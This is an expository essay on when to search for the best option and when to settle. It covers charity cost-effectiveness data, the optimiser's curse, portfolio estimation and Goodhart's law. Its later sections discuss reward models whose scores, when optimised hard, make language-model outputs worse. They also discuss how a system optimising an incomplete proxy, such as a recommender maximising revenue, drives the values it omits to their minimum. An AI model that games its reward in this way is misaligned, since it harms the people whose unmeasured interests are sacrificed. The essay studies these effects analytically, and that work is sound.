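The most widely quoted figures come from global health. In 2006, the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* estimated how many disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) about 100 health interventions avert for each $1,000 spent. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The philosopher Toby Ord used this data in his 2013 essay *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, whose summary says that the most cost-effective interventions can produce as much as 15,000 times the benefit of the least.

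That number is now mostly of historical interest. Development Drums' *Giving what we can*, a podcast interview with Ord, has an April 2012 note saying that the original estimates for treating intestinal worms were wrong. Giving What We Can, the donors' organisation Ord founded, has also stopped relying on the exact figures. Its *A discussion of the data on cost-effectiveness comparisons* argues that the overall pattern still holds, because newer datasets show it too.

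The careers charity 80,000 Hours collected those datasets. Its *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) compares the best 2.5% of options in each dataset with the median and the mean.

| Options | Best 2.5%, as a multiple of the median | Best 2.5%, as a multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health in poorer countries, 2006 edition | 52 | 11 |
| Health in poorer countries, third edition | 38 | 10 |
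| Public health in the UK | 120 | 15 |
| US social policies with positive returns | 68 | 16 |
| Education in low- and middle-income countries | 220 | 20 |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 18 | 8 |
| School education in the UK | 2.3 | 2.2 |

For the two imaginary companies, the best 2.5% of ideas average 4.7 times the mean in the exponential case and 11.7 times in the Pareto case, so most of these datasets look more like the Pareto case. UK school programmes vary less than even the exponential case, and one chosen at random would achieve, on average, nearly half as much as the best ones.

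For someone deciding whether to search, the right comparison is between the best option and the mean, because the mean is what she can expect from picking at random. Comparing the best with the worst is much less informative. As 80,000 Hours points out, that ratio grows without limit as the worst option approaches zero, and in many fields some options do nothing or cause harm. About 70 of some 370 US social policies had negative benefits, and the table leaves these out.

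Some of the figures rest on very few cases. The low- and middle-income dataset had 41 education interventions, and only about 20 interventions were for emissions, so "the best 2.5%" is at most one intervention. The spread is also smaller within a single field. Among US criminal justice policies that did more good than harm, the best 2.5% returned about 20 times their cost and the median policy nearly 5 times.

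Evidence on charities is more recent and more limited. *Giving to others* (Plant, McGuire and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, compared 19 charities by their cost per WELLBY, a one-point rise in one person's wellbeing for one year on a scale from 0 to 10. Costs ranged from about $9 for Pure Earth, which campaigns against lead exposure, to $8,691, or 942 times as much, for Football Beyond Borders, which works with British school students.

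British government guidelines value a WELLBY at £13,000. Football Beyond Borders, the most expensive of the 19 charities, produces one for £6,953, so all of them are good value by this standard. A donor who used the guideline as her threshold would accept whichever charity she looked at first, even though some are hundreds of times more cost-effective than others. This would happen even if she could easily feel the difference between large and small numbers.

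On the published figures, $1,000 buys about 108 WELLBYs from Pure Earth and about 24 on average from a charity picked at random from the list. This donor would therefore give up more than three-quarters of what she could have achieved. That is a large loss, but a factor of four or five describes her choice much better than a factor of 942.

Even that may be too high, because Plant and colleagues took their figures from four evaluators, and within any one evaluator's list the gap between best and worst was only 5-fold to 44-fold. One evaluator, the Happier Lives Institute, where Plant and colleagues work, looked for the most cost-effective charities. The other three mostly assessed British charities that had asked for an evaluation or were convenient to study. Much of the range therefore reflects the difference between working in poor and rich countries, and some of it may reflect differences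 in method. The estimate for Pure Earth rests on studies that followed people over time without a randomised trial, and Plant and colleagues rate the relevance of this evidence as low.

### How much of the measured spread is real

The loss from stopping early depends on how much the options differ in true value, and measured differences can be much larger than true ones. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with 1,000 people who each buy a lottery ticket. One ticket pays out a fortune and the rest pay nothing, so the measured spread is enormous. But every ticket was worth the same when it was bought, so spending a week choosing one would have gained nothing. Data on health programmes could show a similarly misleading spread if many programmes looked equally promising beforehand and a few happened to succeed.

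The charity evaluator GiveWell has closely studied two interventions since they appeared near the top of the 2006 list, which allows a direct check of the list's estimates. The list credited insecticide-treated bednets with preventing 90 DALYs per $1,000, but GiveWell's 2022 estimate works out at about 6, which is 15 times lower. The figure for deworming started at 333 and has fallen by a factor of about ten by 80,000 Hours' reckoning, although uncertain effects on later income now account for most of its value. Some of the fall for bednets came from donors using up the best opportunities, but 80,000 Hours attributes most of it to inaccurate early estimates. GiveWell still recommends bednets more than ten years later, so the list was right to put them among the best even though it greatly overstated their cost-effectiveness.

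The best options may also be unavailable by the time anyone has measured them. Childhood vaccination was among the most cost-effective interventions in the data, but large funders already pay for nearly all of it.

Other considerations suggest that the data *understates* the spread. Researchers usually test things they expect to work, so hopeless ideas rarely reach a trial. Trials also leave out research and lobbying, which have produced some of philanthropy's greatest successes but are hard to measure. A programme's effect also depends on where it operates. The malaria death rate in Burkina Faso is about five times that in Kenya and 50 times that in India, so the same net does far more good in some places than in others.

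80,000 Hours guesses that the best 2.5% of measurable options in a field are really 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, rather than 8 to 20 times, with the lower end more likely. The article's author, Benjamin Todd, says he is not a statistician and would like to see a more rigorous analysis. On his range, someone who picks at random loses between two-thirds and nine-tenths of what the best options offer. But the range is too wide to show whether the true distribution is closer to exponential or Pareto. It therefore doesn't settle whether a donor who takes the first above-average option loses a little or more than half.

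### What people believe about the spread

Most people think charities differ little in cost-effectiveness. The Happier Lives Institute (2025) asked 1,999 Americans how many times more happiness per dollar the most cost-effective charity produces than an average one, and the median answer was 3. It set out to replicate earlier work by Caviola and colleagues, who asked about saving the lives of the world's poorest people and got median answers of about 1.5 from the public and 100 from 45 experts. An Australian survey about global health programmes got 1.44.

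The experts' figure is an opinion rather than a measurement, and "average" could mean the median or the mean. The public's guess of 3 would be within Todd's corrected range if the question had been about one field. But the question covered all charities, and he thinks differences between problem areas are often a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Someone who believes the best charity is only slightly better than the rest will reasonably not look for it. Her mistake differs from scope insensitivity because she would respond to a large difference if she knew about it.

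Caviola and colleagues tested whether people give differently when told how much charities differ. They told some participants that the most effective charity was 1.5 times as effective as an average one, and told others that it was 100 times as effective. Each person then chose between giving an imaginary $100 to the better charity and giving it $60 and the average one $40. In the first group 38% gave everything to the better charity, and in the second 56% did. Correcting beliefs about the difference therefore helped, but 44% of those who heard "100 times" still gave $40 to the average charity, where it would do as much good as 40 cents at the better one. Some of them may have cared about fairness or thought that splitting was more effective.

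### When the spread is large, small or unknown

A chooser should set a high threshold for stopping if the options differ widely, and take the first option if they differ little. The hard case, which Cotton-Barratt identifies, is when she doesn't know how widely they differ.

The company loses money if it guesses the distribution wrong in either direction. If it assumes a Pareto distribution and the truth is exponential, it will hold out for an idea worth at least £16 million. On average, it will run 207 tests, at a cost of about £104 million, to find an idea worth £19 million. If it instead uses the exponential threshold of £5.4 million in a Pareto market, it nets £9.9 million instead of £16 million, a loss of 38%. The company would do better to spend a little on finding out how much the ideas vary before it decides how hard to search.

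A rough calculation is sometimes enough to show that a donor interested in wellbeing should look further. For Britain's Guide Dogs charity, Plant and colleagues divided its 2023 spending on guide dogs (£74 million) by the number of new partnerships between a dog and an owner (469), then by an estimated 4.83 WELLBYs per partnership, based on three small studies. The result is about $41,000 per WELLBY, compared with an average of $18 for the top five charities in their sample. Plant and colleagues call the calculation very shallow, and it counts only the benefit to people. But even if it were wrong by a factor of ten, the gap would still be more than 200-fold.

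Sampling a few options is less reliable, because a small sample usually misses the tail. Suppose the company tests ten ideas to see how much they vary. Half the time, the best of the ten will be worth less than £8.1 million if the distribution is exponential, and less than £6.1 million if it is Pareto. The heavy-tailed market therefore usually looks worse in a small trial, even though a long search is worth more there. Only about one trial in seven would find an idea worth more than £16 million in the Pareto case. Ten full tests would also cost £5 million, nearly as much as the company can hope to net in total in the exponential case. So the trial has to be cheaper than the search, and a narrow range among the first few options is weak evidence that the rest are similar.

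The chooser can also ask what makes the options differ. 80,000 Hours notes that effectiveness is a product of several factors, so a few options can be far better than the rest. The value of a bednet programme depends on how common malaria is, how many people sleep under the nets, and what each net costs. If one programme is five times better than another on each of these, it is 125 times better overall. When the factors are few and vary little, as with taxi routes across a city, a long search gains much less.

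### Scores that span orders of magnitude

Johnston warns that a very sensitive score may leave something out, which complicates the case for searching when scores differ enormously. But in the same comment he says a lot of optimisation is particularly useful when it will reveal very large differences between plans, because a better proxy is unlikely to erase them.

In the bednet example, suppose an option's true value is its score multiplied by a factor the score omits. If that factor varies at most 50-fold between options, as malaria deaths do between Burkina Faso and India, a 2,000-fold lead survives the omission, but a fourfold lead may not. A bigger lead is therefore safer, other things being equal, but he worries that big leads tend to occur where many factors multiply together, which is also where omitting one does the most damage.

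Deworming partly supports his view. The 2006 score counted only health, and GiveWell now thinks that deworming most likely has little effect. It remains a good bet because it is very cheap and there is a small chance that it greatly raises people's incomes later in life. Most of its estimated value comes from something the original score left out. The omitted effect was a possible benefit in this case, but an omitted harm could have reversed the ranking, however large the lead on the score.

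Factors omitted from the score are a reason to distrust the top scorer, but they don't reduce the loss from stopping early. If they are unrelated to the score, the options differ more in true value than the scores suggest, so a chooser who takes the first acceptable option may give up even more. The omitted factors also make it harder for her to tell which option is worth holding out for.

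## Does the highest estimate pick out the best option?

So far, the company choosing a product to launch has learned exactly what each idea is worth by testing it. Real tests only give estimates, which may be too high or too low. Even if profit is the right objective, the idea with the highest estimate may not be the best one, and it will probably earn less than the company expects.

### The optimiser's curse

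Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagine three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each one separately. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero, and they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The chooser takes the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, but the option is worth zero, so on average it falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations.

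The bias comes from the selection, not from a mistake by the analyst, because an option is more likely to come top if its error happens to be positive. This tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated is called the *optimiser's curse*, and it grows with the number of options. Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation that with 30 equally good options the disappointment is about two standard deviations. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) suggests that the same mechanism explains everyday letdowns, such as second dates that are less exciting than the first.

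The chooser in Smith and Winkler's example is disappointed, but would have done no better with either of the other two options, which were also worth zero. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the general point in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that a naive estimate of what the optimiser's decisions will bring is too optimistic, but the decisions themselves aren't bad.

Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values were a distance Δ (delta) apart. An error in the simulation made the disappointments they published much too small, and they replaced the figures in their *Correction* (2007).

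| Distance between true values (Δ) | Chance of picking the best option | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The original figures match the gap between the highest estimate and the value of the *best* option. But a chooser who picks a worse option gets only that option's value, so her disappointment is larger.

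At a distance of 1.0, she picks the best option about three times in four and overestimates what she gets by 0.54. Her option is still worth about 0.7 more on average than one picked at random, which would average the same as the middle option. She overestimates most when the options are equal, which is also when her choice matters least.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the chooser knew beforehand, using Bayes' rule. As before, let G be an option's true value and M its score, with M = G + ξ. Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ² (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). This is the *prior*, the chooser's view before she sees any estimate. Suppose that the errors ξ are also normal, with mean zero and variance σ², and are independent of G. Once she has seen the score M,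 the probability she gives to each possible value of G is proportional to

exp(−(G − μ)²/2τ²) × exp(−(M − G)²/2σ²).

The first factor shrinks as G moves away from what is usual for such options, and the second as G moves away from the estimate. Their product is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the slope to zero gives

(G − μ)/τ² = (M − G)/σ²,

and solving for G gives the corrected estimate:

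E[G | M] = μ + w(M − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls each estimate towards the mean. The weight w is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between options. If the estimates are exact, w is 1 and they need no adjustment. If they are nearly all noise, w is close to 0 and the chooser should expect any option to be roughly average, whatever its estimate.

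When every estimate is equally precise, w is the same for all of them. Shrinkage then lowers the high estimates without changing their order, so the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, but the chooser should expect it to be worth less than its estimate. The next table shows what happens as she compares more options, assuming that true values and errors both have a variance of 1 (so w = ½) and the average option is worth zero.

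| Options compared | Top estimate, on average | What that option is worth | What the best option is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 2.89 | 1.44 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Her disappointment rises from 0.60 to 2.29, but the value of what she gets also rises. Someone who stopped after three options would be less disappointed but end up with about a quarter of the value. The curse alone is therefore not a reason to satisfice.

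Noise does make each further test less useful, which affects when to stop. Suppose each test costs 0.1 and true values have a variance of 1. With exact tests, the stopping rule for the house seller gives a threshold of 0.90, and the company runs 5.4 tests on average. If the errors also have a variance of 1, the rule applies to the corrected estimates, which vary less. The threshold falls to 0.50, and the average falls to 4.2 tests. The company stops sooner because each test is less informative, so this is still instrumental satisficing.

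Choosing the highest corrected estimate doesn't bring the problem back, provided the prior is right. One reader of Muehlhauser's post objected that it would, because the corrected numbers are just a new batch of estimates. Each original estimate is unbiased for a given true value, but the chooser doesn't know that value. A corrected estimate is the average true value of all options that would have produced the score she saw, so it stays accurate on average whichever score she picks.

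There is an exception when someone tests one option repeatedly. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that tries a single change to a recommender system in several experiments. If the company then estimates the effect from only the experiments that passed its launch criteria, it needs a further correction for leaving out the failures.

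### When some estimates are more reliable than others

The ranking can change when the estimates differ in precision. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the chooser has two options:

| | Estimate | Error variance | Weight w | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 3.0 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Option B | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A's estimate is twice B's, but B is the better choice because its expected value is twice A's. A's estimate would have to reach 6 for the two expected values to be equal. A still has about a 27% chance of being the better option.

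She picks B because she expects it to do best by the same objective. She is still optimising, but on a better score than the raw one, so someone who sees only the raw scores would say that she passed over the top option.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of how many coins it holds. The first box is labelled 50, which is exact. For each of the other nine, someone rolled two twenty-sided dice, subtracted one from the other and added the result to the true number of coins. Those boxes are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box labelled 60 looks best, but all nine hold 45 coins. Anyone who picks it gets 15 fewer than expected and five fewer than the first box holds.

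A chooser could have avoided this without knowing what was inside the boxes. The nine numbers have an average of 48.6 and a variance of about 72. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, so real differences between the boxes account for only about 5 of the 72, which makes w about 0.07. The estimate for the box marked 60 then shrinks to 49.4, just below the value of the exact box. The margin is small, and nine numbers are too few to estimate a variance well, but the calculation is enough to show that the 60 deserves little trust.

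This calculation takes the prior from the estimates, which partly answers another reader's complaint that it isn't obvious what prior to use. A wrong prior can leave some of the curse in place. If true values and errors both have a variance of 1, an estimate of 2 should shrink to 1. Someone who thinks true values have a variance of 4 will shrink it only to 1.6 and still be disappointed.

Mudd and colleagues at Meta tested their own shrinkage method on 167 online experiments that had paired replications. It reduced the average error by 12% compared with using the uncorrected results, and a version that adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment reduced it by 21%. The ordinary 90% intervals around the uncorrected results were also correct 92% of the time, so selection had probably not distorted these results badly.

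### Optimised portfolios against equal shares

Investors face the problem on a larger scale. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to choose the best mix of assets for someone who cares about average return and risk. The investor needs to know each asset's expected return, how much its returns fluctuate, and how closely they move with those of every other asset. In practice she estimates these from past returns. The naive alternative, called 1/N, is to put an equal share into each of the N assets, which requires no estimates.

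DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 optimising models with 1/N on seven sets of monthly returns. They estimated each model from past data and then measured its performance in the following months. Their measures included the *Sharpe ratio* (the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns), the certainty equivalent (the risk-free return that an investor would value as much as the portfolio) and the amount of trading each model required. None of the 14 was consistently better than 1/N on any of these measures.

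*1/N* (2006), an earlier draft of the paper, shows with an example how a small error can do so much damage. Two assets both have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. Suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%. Because the assets move almost together, buying the first and short-selling the second appears to earn the extra point with little risk. The model's optimal portfolio then has 635% of her wealth in the first asset, funded by a short position of 535% in the second.

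She estimates that this portfolio will return about 14.4%. It will actually return 8%, as would any other mix of the two, and its volatility is 26% instead of 20%. This portfolio multiplies a one-point error by more than six, whereas an equal split would have halved it. The estimates for different portfolios therefore vary greatly in precision, and the search tends to pick those with the least reliable estimates.

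DeMiguel and colleagues used figures typical of the US stock market to calculate how much data the basic Markowitz model would need to beat 1/N. It would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) with 25 assets and more than 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

Several of the 14 models already used Bayesian shrinkage, and they didn't consistently beat 1/N either. Correcting the estimates helps less when there are many quantities to estimate and little data. The model with the best Sharpe ratios ignored expected returns, which are the hardest to estimate, and ruled out short-selling, but even its advantage over 1/N was not statistically significant in any dataset. This is partly because returns are so noisy that a real but modest advantage would be hard to detect.

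The draft presents 1/N only as a benchmark, explicitly not as a recommendation. According to the draft, optimisation should outperform 1/N when the investor has a long run of data, the best portfolio really is much better than equal shares, and there are few assets.

The paper started a long argument. An article in the trade magazine *Benefits Canada* objected that rules such as 1/N fail to use essential investment knowledge. The objection is reasonable because an investor can draw on more than ten years of past returns. Other researchers proposed optimising rules that they said beat 1/N. Bowei Li tests 13 of these rules on many datasets, because success on a few could result from selection. Someone who tries many rules and reports the winner is also choosing the highest of several noisy scores.

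*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the study with data up to 2023. Its results for the basic Markowitz model show the optimiser's curse directly. The "promised" column gives the optimised portfolio's Sharpe ratio on the data used to choose it, and the "delivered" column gives its Sharpe ratio on later data.

| Assets | Number | Promised | Delivered | 1/N |
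|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the S&P 500 | 11 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| US industries | 11 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| National stock markets | 9 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| US market and two standard trading strategies | 3 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, with the market | 21 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| The same groups, with the market and three strategies | 24 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

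The optimised portfolio performed worse than estimated in all six datasets and worse than 1/N in four. In the last dataset, its Sharpe ratio was more than twice that of 1/N, but its certainty equivalent was lower. Gelmini and Uberti found that more strategies beat 1/N than in the original study, which they attribute to more volatile markets, but no strategy beat it in every case.

These results favour a simple default over a search based on poor estimates, but they don't favour satisficing as such. An investor who stopped at the first portfolio with an estimated Sharpe ratio above 0.4 would be relying on the same unreliable estimates.

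### When a few errors are enormous

The shrinkage formula relied on normal errors, which are almost never very large. Suppose true values and errors both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and an option scores 10. It could be worth 0 with an error of 10, or worth 5 with an error of 5. For a normal distribution with this mean and variance, the likelihood of a value x is proportional to e^(−x²/2). The first combination therefore has a likelihood proportional to e^(−50) and the second to e^(−25), so the second is about 70 billion times as likely. The chooser should expect the option to be worth about 5, or about 10 if it scored 20. With normal values and errors, a higher score always predicts a higher value.

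Some errors are heavy-tailed. A misplaced decimal point, for example, can make an estimate ten or a thousand times too large. An extreme score may then be much more likely to come from a single huge error than from a moderately large error combined with a moderately high value. In that case, the score is mostly evidence of a measurement error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work through cases in which true value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Suppose the chooser keeps only options that score above some t greater than 1. If the errors follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, an option worth g passes with probability

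e^(−λ(t − g)) = e^(−λt) × e^(λg).

Raising t multiplies this probability by the same factor for every option. The mix of good and bad options among the survivors therefore stays the same, and further selection does not improve it.

If the errors instead follow a power law like the Pareto distribution, with exponent a and smallest error η, the probability for large t is (η/(t − g))^a. When t is 1,000, an option worth 1 needs an error of 999 to pass and an option worth 0 needs an error of 1,000, so bad options pass almost as often as good ones. The average value of the options that pass falls back to 0.5, the average for all options.

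The next table compares the two cases, with errors that average 0.1 in both. The power law has an exponent of 2.5 and a smallest error of 0.06.

| Options kept | Average value, exponential errors | Average value, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Top 1% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Top one in a million | 0.90 | 0.51 |

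With power-law errors, selecting the top tenth works very well, but selecting the top one in a million is hardly better than picking at random. The extra selection loses nearly everything the chooser had gained, though the average doesn't drop below 0.5, because these errors are independent of value.

With heavy-tailed errors, the correct ranking can also differ from the ranking by score even when every estimate is equally precise. In the power-law case, a score just above 1 suggests a better option than a score of 5 does, so a chooser who knew how the errors behaved would pick the option with the lower score.

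*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two more general results about what happens as the required score t rises without limit. Both assume that the error is independent of true value and that true value has a finite mean.

- **The average value of the survivors falls back to the average for all options** if the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense called subexponential) and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. The exact requirement is that t^p × P(G > t)/P(ξ > t) approaches zero for some p greater than 1.
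- **The average value of the survivors grows without limit** if true value has no upper bound and P(ξ > t + 1)/P(ξ > t) approaches zero. This means that each extra unit of error is rarer than the last by an ever larger factor.

Normal errors meet the requirement for unlimited growth. Exponential errors don't, because each extra unit is rarer by the same factor every time.

Kwa and colleagues note that their model could also describe a satisficer who picks at random from the options above her threshold. A very high threshold therefore doesn't protect her from heavy-tailed errors. In the power-law case above, a satisficer with a threshold of 5 would get an option worth 0.55 on average.

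True value can have a heavy tail too, as it may in global health. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when value and error both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. If true value does, extreme scores mostly reflect extreme value, and the correlation between score and value among the top options approaches 1. If the error does, the correlation eventually turns negative as selection becomes stricter, though in one of their examples selection becomes harmful only at about the top one in four million.

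### How selective to be

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for when errors may be heavy-tailed. If ρ is the correlation between score and true value across all options, the chooser should keep at least a fraction of roughly √(1/ρ² − 1) of them. That is about half the options when the correlation is 0.9, and 14% when it is 0.99. To select the top 1% safely, she would need a correlation of 0.99995.

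The rule is very cautious. In the power-law case in the table, the correlation is about 0.96 and the rule keeps 31% of the options, which are worth 0.84 on average. Selecting the top 10% instead raises this to 0.93. If the errors are normal, there is no point at which stricter selection becomes harmful, so a chooser who followed the rule would lose a lot of value without avoiding any harm. The rule does show that even a high correlation is weak evidence about the options with the very highest scores, because nearly all the options used to calculate it have ordinary scores.

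Whether errors are independent of true value matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true value is normally distributed with a variance of 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other options have exact scores. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. But a score of 10 is far more likely to come from an ordinary option with a large error than from an option worth 10. Kwa and colleagues say that as the required score rises, the average value of the options that meet it approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, the top of the noisy range, which is still an ordinary value.

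Errors that depend on value can also do unlimited damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance for every option, but has a heavier tail for worse options. As selection tightens, the average value of the selected options falls without limit, which is much worse than picking at random. This problem can't be detected from the average error or its variance.

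Some evidence from machine learning suggests that dependence between error and quality is a practical problem. Developers train language models using reward models, which learn from human ratings to score a model's answers. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. Yet earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found that optimising hard for such scores eventually makes the answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on quality. However, they measured only two fairly small reward models and could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so they may have missed some extreme scores.

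### Finding out how the errors behave

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can know in advance where optimisation will start to do harm. To find that point, a chooser would need to know the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between score and true value, which she can't measure if she can't write down the true value. The paper is about general-purpose AI systems and calls the harmful case a "plausible default" for them, because human preferences are complex and a score can go wrong in many ways. It doesn't prove this, and the mathematical results it relies on cover only particular families of distributions.

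The argument is weaker when the objective is right and only the measurements are noisy. The company can then test an idea again and compare the results, as Meta could with its replicated experiments. A few hundred repeats will show the typical size of the errors, but they may miss rare, large ones. An error that occurs once in 10,000 tests will probably not appear in those repeats, but it would occur about 100 times in a search through a million ideas.

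Taking the median of repeated measurements can also make the tail lighter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that averaging several scores reduces the typical error but leaves the tail as heavy as the heaviest tail among them, since one extreme score can still greatly raise the average. The median of three independent measurements is far too high only if at least two of them are. If each measurement has a one in 1,000 chance of being far too high, the chance for the median is about three in a million.

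Capping the scores is simpler, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can do harm when the true value is itself heavy-tailed. In their example, a stock-trading program whose rewards stop at a fixed limit has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. A company looking for a rare, very successful product would have the same problem, because a cap low enough to remove the worst errors could also hide that product. The company would do better to test the highest scorers again.

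## What happens when the objective leaves something out?

Suppose now that the chooser knows exactly how well each option does on the stated objective, so the optimiser's curse can't arise, but the objective covers only part of what she cares about. Bob's objective had this problem when he planned Alice's journey. Even if all his travel times had been correct, Alice would still have minded the parachute.

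Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this problem as follows:

1. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature the chooser cares about. True value rises whenever any feature rises.
2. Resources are limited. Every feature has a cost, more of it always costs more, and the total cost cannot exceed a fixed limit.
3. Each feature has a lower bound.
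4. The proxy depends on only some of the features, and rises with each of those. The others are the *unmentioned* features.

An optimiser then changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as the cost limit allows.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so true value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the four numbers at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement quality.

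Suppose no feature can fall below zero and the site begins with plenty of diversity and well-being. The next table shows what happens if the system raises the two measured features together and lowers the other two equally.

| Each measured feature | Each unmentioned feature | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
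| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

True value rises by a quarter and then falls below where it started. The last step raises the proxy by only 1% but reduces true value by 12%.

### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles on a state with the highest possible proxy score, every feature the proxy omits is at its lower bound. Suppose one of these features, such as diversity, is still above its minimum. The optimiser can lower it slightly without changing the proxy score. This brings resource use below the limit, because less of any feature takes fewer resources. The optimiser can then use the freed resources to increase revenue slightly, which raises the proxy score. So the original state did not have the highest possible score.

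An optimiser will cut diversity if diversity uses resources that could go to revenue instead. In NeurIPS's referee reports on *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer complains that the conclusions depend heavily on such assumptions and that the paper barely discusses them. The complaint is fair, because unmentioned features sometimes support the measured ones. Suppose a school maximises exam marks and tired pupils do badly in exams. Cutting their sleep wouldn't help raise marks, so the school has a reason to protect sleep even though nobody listed it as a goal. Alice had no such protection, because Bob could go faster by spending more of her money and putting her at greater risk.

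The proof uses only the proxy and the cost, not true value, so it also applies when someone cares about one thing but measures another because the two usually go together. If a school cares only about learning but maximises marks, and the two compete for lesson time, the proxy omits learning, so learning falls to its minimum.

### Happiness and beauty

The theorem doesn't establish that the result is bad. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks when the result is bad. He calls these cases *proxy failure*, a term he takes from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, which describes similar failures in fields from government to evolution.

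Neth's example has two features, which could be happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the cost limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature doubles the resources it needs, so having a lot of one feature and little of the other is wasteful. In the best state, each feature gets 10 units of resources, which gives x = y = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 and a true value of about 6.64.

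Suppose someone can't measure beauty and maximises happiness alone. Beauty falls to zero, where it still uses 2^0 = 1 of the 20 units available, leaving 19 for happiness. Happiness is then x = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25, which is also the total. Compared with the best state, she has 0.93 more happiness and 3.32 less beauty.

Whether this leaves her worse off depends on where she started. If she started at (3, 3), worth 6, she has lost 1.75. If she started at (2, 2), worth 4, she has gained 0.25, but she may have passed through a much better state on the way. Raising happiness from 2 to 4 without changing beauty would have used the whole cost limit and brought her to a state worth 6. She would then have given up two units of beauty for a quarter of a unit of happiness.

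### When full optimisation does harm

Sometimes the chooser loses nothing by leaving out a feature. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y, with lower bounds of zero on both features. Maximising the proxy leads to (0, 5), which also maximises true value. The omitted feature, x, falls to its minimum, as the theorem requires, but no value is lost because a unit of x uses as much of the limit as a unit of y and adds only half as much true value.

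Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition, which Neth calls *Compactness*, to separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones. It concerns the set of states that are within the cost limit and have at least a given true value, ignoring the lower bounds. Whatever that value is, the set must include its edges and not extend for ever in any direction. The example with exponential costs meets this condition because happiness can never exceed log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 however much beauty someone gives up, so if beauty keeps falling, the total eventually drops below any level. The linear example doesn't meet it, because giving up two units of x for one of y leaves true value unchanged and saves resources, and this trade can be repeated indefinitely.

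If Compactness holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy can push true value below any given level, provided that a feature the proxy omits has a low enough lower bound. Suppose beauty could fall to −10 instead of stopping at zero. Maximising happiness would raise happiness by only another 0.07, to 4.32, and reduce the total to −5.68.

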